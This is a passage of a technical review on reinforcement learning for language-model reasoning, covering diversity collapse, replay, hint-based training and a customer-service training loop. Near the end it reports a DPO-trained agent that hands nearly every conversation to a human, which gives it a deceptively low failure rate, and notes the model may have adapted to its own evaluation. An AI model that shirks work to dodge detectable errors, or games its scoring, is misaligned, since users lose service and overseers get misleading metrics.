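| DPH-RL | 38.5% | 58.1% | 0.429 | 0.062 |
| Reward for unlikely solutions | 23.8% | 56.5% | 0.286 | 0.098 |
| GRPO with constant replay | 37.6% | 59.3% | 0.439 | 0.069 |
| GRPO with adaptive replay | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.435 | 0.064 |

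DPH-RL kept slightly more variety than GRPO but solved fewer problems within eight attempts at each. Rewarding unlikely solutions cut first-attempt accuracy by 14 points. It also made the model's text more varied, as measured by semantic distance, but reduced the share of distinct equations.

High variety can be a sign of failure. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained with another method that rewards entropy among correct solutions, almost never repeated an equation, but its first-attempt accuracy fell from 20.9% to 5.3%. The same method worked reasonably well on the larger model. These variety scores include wrong answers. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, mostly with the settings that each method's developers recommend.

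### Replaying solutions that are disappearing

Li and colleagues' method, adaptive replay, starts by having the original model attempt each training problem 128 times. From the correct attempts, it stores up to three with very different embeddings. During reinforcement learning, it trains the model on a stored solution only when the current model assigns that solution a lower probability than the original model did.

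If the solution's log-probability per token has fallen by b on average, its replay weight is 1 − e^(−b). A fall of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.1, and a fall of 1 gives 0.63. Within the solution, training concentrates on the tokens that have lost the most probability.

On the larger model, adaptive replay restored 41% to 43% of the variety that GRPO had removed, depending on the measure, and 59% to 66% on the smaller one. First-attempt accuracy didn't fall on either model. Half of the larger model's 3.3-point lead over GRPO comes from four problems on a 40-problem test, so the lead is less impressive than it looks. Constant replay kept about as much variety but didn't improve accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed the rule that decides when to replay a solution, the model stayed close to its starting point throughout training.

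None of these measures identifies a strategy, since two solutions can contain different equations and still follow the same plan. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using five tasks in which a program both checks a solution and determines its type, or mode. The modes are different routes to the same answer in two of the tasks, and different valid results, such as two ways of colouring a network, in the other three.

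Their measure of variety is the probability that two correct solutions have different modes:

1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is mode c's share of the correct solutions. A model that uses two methods in a ratio of 3 to 1 scores 0.375. At 24 to 1, the ratio in the earlier example after training to 99% accuracy, it scores 0.08. The measure doesn't rise merely because the model gets more answers right.

Reinforcement learning lowered this score in 14 of 15 comparisons on a three-billion-parameter model. The leading commercial models are also highly repetitive on these tasks. For 128 networks, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a correct colouring on all eight attempts, but it averaged only 1.16 different colourings per network. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition, because the model wasn't compared with an earlier version.

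The remedy, Re:Max, stores one example of each new mode when the model first finds it. It then trains on all stored modes equally, however often the model found each one. Its store can grow during training, unlike Li and colleagues' fixed one. Re:Max needs no extra rollouts, but it adds a training step on up to 16 stored solutions each time a problem comes up.

For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% over Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and nearly doubled the effective number of modes. Part of that gain may come from its different reinforcement learning objective, but replay also improved both measures when d'Aliberti and colleagues added it to Dr. GRPO. Replaying modes in proportion to how often the model had found them, instead of equally, gave similar accuracy across the five tasks but less variety. This suggests that equal weighting protects rare modes, while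 the accuracy comes from replay in general.

The gains were modest on harder problems. On one set of colouring problems, replay raised the effective number of modes under Dr. GRPO from 1.04 to 1.55, but the model still relied mostly on one answer. A KL penalty preserved variety better than replay on two tasks where the starting model was already varied. Averaged over three tasks, though, the KL penalty gave a lower pass@8 than replay at the same level of variety.

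The extra modes helped when a task changed after the models had answered. d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers from each model and then altered the task, for example by removing an ingredient from a recipe problem. The models trained with replay were more likely to have at least one of the eight still work.

### Do lost approaches survive inside the model?

A model may stop using an approach it can still carry out. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could see exactly which ones a model had stopped finding.

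In one experiment, a three-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Between steps 50 and 275, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 60% to 39%. On the 58 problems that the model solved at both points, the share of possible solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 56% to 29%. The model therefore solved a narrower range of problems and found a narrower range of solutions to the ones it still solved.

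Zhou and Li then gave the late model only the first number and operation of a valid solution, such as "4 ×". It completed a solution with that opening 21% of the time, compared with 2% without the hint. They also found 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. Given one of these, the late model succeeded 53% of the time, about as often as the early model (48%).

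Some of the lost problems were recoverable in the same way. At step 275, the model failed to solve 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each. When Zhou and Li inserted a valid opening into its failed attempts at these problems, the model completed a solution with that opening 18% of the time. Coverage can therefore fall because a model no longer starts solutions that it could still finish.

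The test makes recovery easier than in practice, because a solver supplied only openings that led to a solution and left few steps to complete. On two sets of ordinary mathematics problems, models trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 85% and 71% of the time when they started from a first calculation that only the original model had used. Zhou and Li found that errors in later steps matter more in longer solutions.

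On one word problem, a seven-billion-parameter model stopped using one of its strategies after reinforcement learning. Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, and drops 5, which leaves him with 110. The task is to find how many he baked last year. The original model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After reinforcement learning, it never did so in 64 attempts, and in 53 of them it set up the same kind of equation instead.

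Asking the late Countdown model for a different method barely helped, raising the share of possible solutions it found from 11.1% to 12.5%. Raising the sampling temperature brought the share to 12.7% but lowered first-attempt accuracy by 1.4 points.

### Training on a second method

Two other projects build different solution methods into training. In *ROAM-GRPO*, Duan and Thomson (2026) wait until the model reliably solves a problem, then show it one of its own solutions and ask for one that uses a different method. A larger model judges whether each new solution is sound and distinct, and they train the model on the most distinct one together with a normal solution. The model writes its own solutions but depends on an outside judge.

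After 6,000 steps, the method's first-attempt accuracy on hard MATH problems was 55.5%, well below the 69.7% for plain GRPO. Their best pass@16 scores were similar, at 89.8% and 91.0%. When Duan and Thomson started the method only after 5,000 steps of GRPO, pass@16 on a harder test peaked at 46.0%, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. They chose both peaks using the test results, and the score fluctuated afterwards.

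Claude Opus 5.5 also sorted the solutions by core strategy. On MATH, the ROAM-GRPO model used an average of 0.25 more correct methods per problem than the GRPO model. The increase is probably real, since these methods came from fewer correct solutions, but it is small compared with the 14-point loss of accuracy.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, avoided that trade-off in their experiments. They define a strategy as a group of solutions whose probabilities training tends to raise or lower together. In a sample of correct MATH solutions, these groups roughly matched methods that people would recognize. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning concentrates on one strategy per problem until too few strategies remain to sustain accuracy, and performance collapses.

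They also argue that a fixed KL penalty can't stop this when one strategy earns a clearly higher average reward. Suppose one strategy succeeds 80% of the time, another succeeds 70% of the time, and the penalty has a weight of 0.01. Their formula multiplies the ratio of the first strategy's probability to the second's by e^(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000.

That calculation treats each strategy's success rate as fixed. The ideal update acts on individual solutions, so it would mostly remove the wrong ones within each strategy and change the ratio by only about 14%. But in practice, the runs with a KL penalty also collapsed. On a multiple-choice science test, strategies concentrated but accuracy did not collapse, which the researchers attribute to the small number of possible answers.

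Mesh Learning gives the model the names of four methods for solving each training problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes these names in advance, without calculations or answers. An extra term in the objective slows the growth of the methods that are gaining probability fastest and strengthens those that lag behind. At test time, the model gets no list and proposes a method itself.

A four-billion-parameter model trained with named methods and a balancing term scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best competing approach, a difference of four problems out of 30. On MATH-500 it scored 86.8%, compared with 84.3%. Training with the named methods but without the balancing term brought little or no improvement, so the names alone don't explain the gain. Balancing named methods also encourages varied strategies more directly than rewarding different wording does.

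### Going back to earlier versions

An earlier version of the model may still use approaches that the latest version has dropped. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. The averaged model had better pass@1 and pass@k on several mathematics datasets, while stopping early or changing the temperature improved one but worsened the other. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

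Zhou and Li applied a similar idea to their Countdown model after reinforcement learning. They blended layers 20 to 28 of the late model with the same layers from step 50. The share of possible solutions found in 64 attempts rose from 11.1% to 15.2%. These solutions differed in their arithmetic, so the gain can't come from wording alone. First-attempt accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 27.8% before, a difference within the margin of error.

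Taking half of the attempts from each checkpoint, without changing the weights, raised the share further, to 21.1%. Average accuracy per attempt fell to 16.1% because the early model is much weaker. That may be acceptable when a program can check every answer, but not for a user who sees only one. Both approaches require developers to save early checkpoints before they know which skills will decline.

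An archive can also hold whole agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps its earlier working versions and can start a new line of development from any of them. It outperformed a variant that always built on its latest version. The underlying language model didn't change, so this result supports keeping several lines of search open but doesn't show that an archive prevents a model from losing skills in training.

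## Getting outside help on problems the model cannot solve

A model that trains on its own successes can learn from a problem only if it sometimes solves it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at zero for all 156 steps. Developers can make the model's attempts more random, but this has helped little on the hardest problems. Showing the model part of a solution often works, although somebody has to supply that part.

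### Why more randomness is not enough

Suppose a solution needs ten unusual steps, and the model takes each one 10% of the time. It then finds the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. Doubling the chance of every step improves this only to about once in ten million.

*POPE* tested three remedies on the 256 hard problems from its mixing experiments. One was a bonus for entropy, but entropy rose out of control early in training and never came back down. The share of problems solved within eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

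The researchers also loosened GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. A looser limit should help rare correct solutions, because their words start out improbable. Entropy again grew sharply, but no additional problems became solvable. According to the researchers, one or two updates can't make a whole rare solution likely. The updates mostly raise the probability of words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which can lead to many different continuations, and make the model less sure of its usual choices.

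The third remedy was to train directly on pass@k instead of average accuracy. If c of n rollouts are correct, a correct rollout earns k/n and a wrong one earns

(k/n)·[1 − C(n−1−c, k−1)/C(n−1, k−1)]

When c is 0, the two binomial coefficients are equal, so the bracket is zero and every rollout gets zero reward. The objective puts a large weight on a first success but can't reinforce one that the model hasn't sampled. With a large k, the model can also learn nothing from a success it has sampled. With eight rollouts, one of them correct, and k = 8, the wrong rollouts get the same reward as the right one, so every reward is zero after the algorithm subtracts the group's average. In the experiments, raising k lowered both average accuracy and the number of hard problems solved.

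In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) got a similar result on a graph-search task. Rewards for partial progress, incentives for diversity and finer credit assignment all failed when the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm. Easier graph searches probably require the same skill as harder ones, which may explain why they helped here even though easy mathematics problems hindered progress on hard ones in *POPE*.

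### Starting from part of a solution

Privileged on-policy exploration, the method that gives *POPE* its name, shows the model the opening of a known solution during training. It works as follows:

1. Take a reference solution to each hard problem, for example one written by a person, and cut it at evenly spaced points.
2. Find the shortest opening from which the starting model succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
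3. Instruct the model to study the opening and complete the solution.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening.

The model never trains to reproduce the opening. It earns reward only for what it writes afterwards.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of rollouts, replacing some unaided attempts with attempts that get help of this kind makes a success more likely exactly when the success rate is higher with help than without it. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time alone and 20% of the time with help, 16 unaided attempts have a 1.6% chance of including a success, while eight unaided and eight helped attempts have an 83% chance. Hints also help outside mathematics. In *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), which trained models to recommend products, they cut the share of groups without a signal from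 about 55% to 12% on one dataset and from 63% to 17% on another.

A model that practices with the opening of a solution supplied must later solve the problem without it, so the skill has to carry over. *POPE* explains this by splitting a solution into reaching a promising intermediate point and finishing from there. Suppose the model manages each part 1% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.01% of the time. If practice with the opening raises the success rate on the second part to 50%, the unaided success rate rises to 0.5%. A group of eight unaided rollouts then contains a success about 4% of the time instead of 0.08%, and ordinary reinforcement learning can continue from there.

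The model's habit of going back over earlier steps should help too, because restating or rechecking the opening in its own words lets it practise from points it could plausibly reach alone. To test this, the researchers told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the opening. It then solved more problems when given an opening but fewer on its own, as the explanation predicts.

### Results, and a comparison with imitation

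The table shows accuracy on the hard training problems, without any opening, and on two competitions, AIME 2025 and the generally harder HMMT 2025.

| Training | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard problems, with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
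| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| Same, with openings | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% | 70.4% |
| Imitating the full solution | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| Imitating the opening plus the model's own ending | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% | 50.9% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, the openings raised pass@16 by about 10 points, or roughly 25 of the 256 problems. They mattered most when easy problems dominated the mixture, raising first-attempt accuracy on the hard set from 2.2% to 14.0%. The openings then made no difference on AIME 2025 but raised pass@16 on HMMT 2025 by 10 points. The model had no reference solutions to those competition problems, so this gain is better evidence of general improvement than the gain on the training set.

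Fine-tuning on the same reference solutions made the model worse at both competitions. The researchers found that fitting the solutions closely led to memorization and left the model with too little variety to explore. Stopping earlier produced a model that did not write reliably in either its own style or the reference's. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on the openings and the model's own endings did not repair the damage.

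None of these measures counts the different approaches a model uses. Because each hard problem comes with the opening of just one solution, training this way could widen the range of problems a model solves while steering it towards a single approach to each. In one example, the trained model's unaided solution reused several ideas from the reference solution.

### When the skill does not carry over

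A model that improves with hints may not improve without them. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, construct a small example in which training with hints selects a policy that is useless without them. In their experiments on models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, methods that trained on hinted prompts did worse than plain GRPO, which suggests that how well the gains carry over to prompts without hints depends on model size.

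A model that trains on rollouts written with a hint must later work without it. To correct for this mismatch, each rollout can be weighted by the probability of its text without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. If the success rate is p without the hint and q with it, correct rollouts get an average weight of p/q and wrong ones (1 − p)/(1 − q). With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, these weights are 0.02 and 1.98. A success that depended heavily on the hint therefore gets almost no credit, while a failure despite the hint is penalized more heavily.

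For a seven-billion-parameter model, the correction raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 3.9 points over plain GRPO, but it has a drawback on the hardest problems. In Agrawal and colleagues' simplified analysis, the total push towards correct solutions is proportional to p(1 − q), which brings back the factor of p that leaves hard problems with little training signal. The model gets many small pushes instead of a rare large one, and if p is zero it gets none.

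In *PIVOT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on Survo, a logic game that it almost never solved. Training it with openings from correct solutions, in the style of *POPE*, barely helped. When they also trained it to match a stronger model's next-word probabilities on the supplied text, it solved 87% of the test puzzles within eight attempts.

Letting the student start worked better still. When the stronger model took over after the student's first 512 tokens, the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose to 90% on Survo, from 43% to 56% on Minesweeper, and from 3% to 17% on a third game, Kakurasu. Replacing the student's opening with one written by the stronger model lowered performance on Minesweeper. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from help that continues or corrects its own reasoning.

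Imitation failed in *POPE* but helped in Yang and colleagues' work. The source of the text may explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues' teacher belonged to the same model family as the student, while people wrote many of the solutions in *POPE*. Matching a range of probable next words also disrupts the student less than copying one fixed text. *POPE* concedes that openings may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, and that the model may then need explicit targets.

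### How much help to give

Ding and colleagues compared four kinds of help in filtered self-training. They gave each model up to eight more attempts at the problems it often failed, with one of the following:

- the final answer;
- the full reference reasoning;
- feedback on a failed attempt from Llama3-70B-Instruct, a larger model that could see the reference solution;
- the first steps of the reference reasoning, with more steps after each failure.

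The table gives the results for Llama3-8B. Accuracy is the average over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Extra attempts | Total samples | Training problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 64, no help | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| With the answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| With the full reasoning | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| With feedback | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
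| With the first steps | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

All four kinds of help beat unaided sampling while using well under half as many samples. When given the first steps of a solution, the model solved the fewest training problems but became the most accurate after training, and the same was true for two of the other three models. Extra training solutions evidently help less when the model does less of the reasoning itself. A model that has seen the answer can also pass the filter by copying it, even if its reasoning is poor. When shown the full reasoning, models tended to skip steps, which Ding and colleagues call hint short-cutting.

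If partial help is best, trainers must still choose how quickly to withdraw it. Zhu and Han had DeepSeek-V3.2 write step-by-step solutions to the 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had initially failed. Before any training, they measured how often Qwen3-1.7B solved a problem within eight attempts when given part of the solution.

| Share of the teacher's steps shown | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
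| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Showing the model a quarter of a solution's steps was enough to produce a useful training signal on a third of the problems. The training method, Monotone Frontier Curriculum, sets a maximum number of steps to show for each problem, starting with the full solution. Each time the model visits a problem, the method draws a random whole number from zero to the maximum and shows that many steps. If at least half of the eight rollouts succeed, that number becomes the new maximum. Failures never raise the maximum. On average, the model works unaided on one visit in five when the maximum is four steps, and on one in two when it is one step.

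Zhu and Han trained with the curriculum on 128 of the problems and with plain GRPO on all 2,000, using the same number of training steps. Average first-attempt accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 36.8% before training to 47.3% with the curriculum and 44.3% with GRPO. Fine-tuning on the teacher's full solutions raised it to 39.8%.

The curriculum also raised coverage. On the 90 AIME problems, where GRPO had lifted pass@256 only from 57.8% to 60.0%, the curriculum reached 70.0%, solving nine more problems than GRPO, all without hints. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gained the same 10 points over GRPO. Since other runs of reinforcement learning have lost coverage, this is some of the strongest evidence that outside help can widen what a model solves. But the main comparison has no run on the same 128 problems without help, so it doesn't separate the teacher's effect from the effect of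 concentrating on hard problems.

### An outside model that diagnoses failures

Many real tasks have no reference solution to cut into pieces. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop for a customer-service agent at a food-delivery company, where no program can certify that a whole conversation went well. The aim was to replace GPT-5.4 with a cheaper in-house model of 31 billion parameters. After initial training on past conversations, the model served part of the live traffic, and its failures became the training data for the next version.

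Each round runs as follows:

1. An external frontier model inspects the in-house model's conversations, and a separate review confirms or rejects each suspected failure.
2. The external model works out the cause. If a tool or a written procedure was at fault, engineers repair it, and the model doesn't train on the failure.
3. The loop cuts the conversation at the model's first wrong decision. An outside model proposes the smallest correction that the information available at that moment would justify, and a separate verifier checks it.
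4. The in-house model writes a new reply at that point. A frozen copy of the same model, which can see the diagnosis and the correction, serves as the teacher, and training moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The new version must score at least as well as the old one on simulated conversations. It then needs a comparison with GPT-5.4 on live traffic and a person's approval.

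The student never sees the diagnosis and isn't trained to copy the correction. Jiang and colleagues use an outside model for diagnosis because they expect a model that judged its own failures to reinforce its errors, as happened in loops that relied on a model's own votes. Separating the causes of failure also keeps the student from learning to work around a broken tool. They did not test a version in which the student diagnosed its own failures, so the experiments don't show how much the outside model contributes.

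The table shows the model's results over five rounds. The failure rate comes from inspecting the simulated conversations, and the last column compares the model's user satisfaction to GPT-5.4's in the same period.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Failure rate | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 |
| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 |
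| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 |
| Round 5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.6% | – |

Failures fell sharply, from about 36 to 11 of the 559 cases. But the loop uses the same inspection procedure to find training failures and to score new versions, so the model may have partly adapted to that procedure. User satisfaction, a more independent measure, reached parity with GPT-5.4, and the small leads in the last two rounds could easily be due to chance. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, which makes the trend over rounds harder to attribute to training.

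One type of request made up 37.8% of the conversations in an early snapshot, so Jiang and colleagues divided the initial training data as evenly as possible among regions and types of request. In the last round, they compared ways of learning from the same 280 corrections. Fine-tuning on the corrected replies produced a model that called tools without stopping. DPO produced one that immediately handed nearly every conversation to a human. That model passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, but its failure rate was just 1.9% because it did too little to make many detectable mistakes. Self-distillation kept the pass rate at 94.1%.

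### Is this still self-improvement?

One could object that a model isn't improving itself if it needs reference solutions, a stronger teacher or an outside diagnosis. Yang, Xerri and colleagues define self-improvement in a way that allows a teacher but not continuing human supervision. *POPE* and Zhu and Han's curriculum can meet that condition once the solutions exist. *CARE* doesn't, because people repair tools and approve each release. Jiang and colleagues accept this and use "self" only for the source of the training experience and the model that acts as teacher.

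The distinction is also one of degree, because an answer key is outside help too. It only selects among the model's own attempts, though, while a partial solution supplies steps the model might never have produced. In these experiments the models still wrote most of their own reasoning, and copying complete solutions worked much worse. The stronger form of the objection is about how far such a loop can go after the help runs out.

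Teacher models also fail on some problems. Zhu and Han had to discard 11 of their 147 problems because DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on them. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a comparison method provided no opening for a question if the teacher failed all four attempts at it. A developer training the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, and there may be no existing solution to an open research problem.

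Some outside help can be given without a solution. A proposer can write easier problems related to an unsolved target, and a verifier can give credit for partial progress. *T1* (2026) used partial credit to train an agent to carry out long tasks on a computer. Complete successes were too rare to learn from, so the developers rewarded the agent for each requirement it met. This only works for tasks whose parts can be checked separately, and it doesn't always lead to a full solution, as Prakash and Buvanesh found when their rewards for partial progress failed.

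Help on solved problems may also carry over to unsolved ones. The models improved on HMMT and AIME problems for which they had received no hints. But people had already solved all of those problems, and the problems were similar to those in the training set. These experiments did not test whether the same training would help a leading model with problems that nobody has solved.
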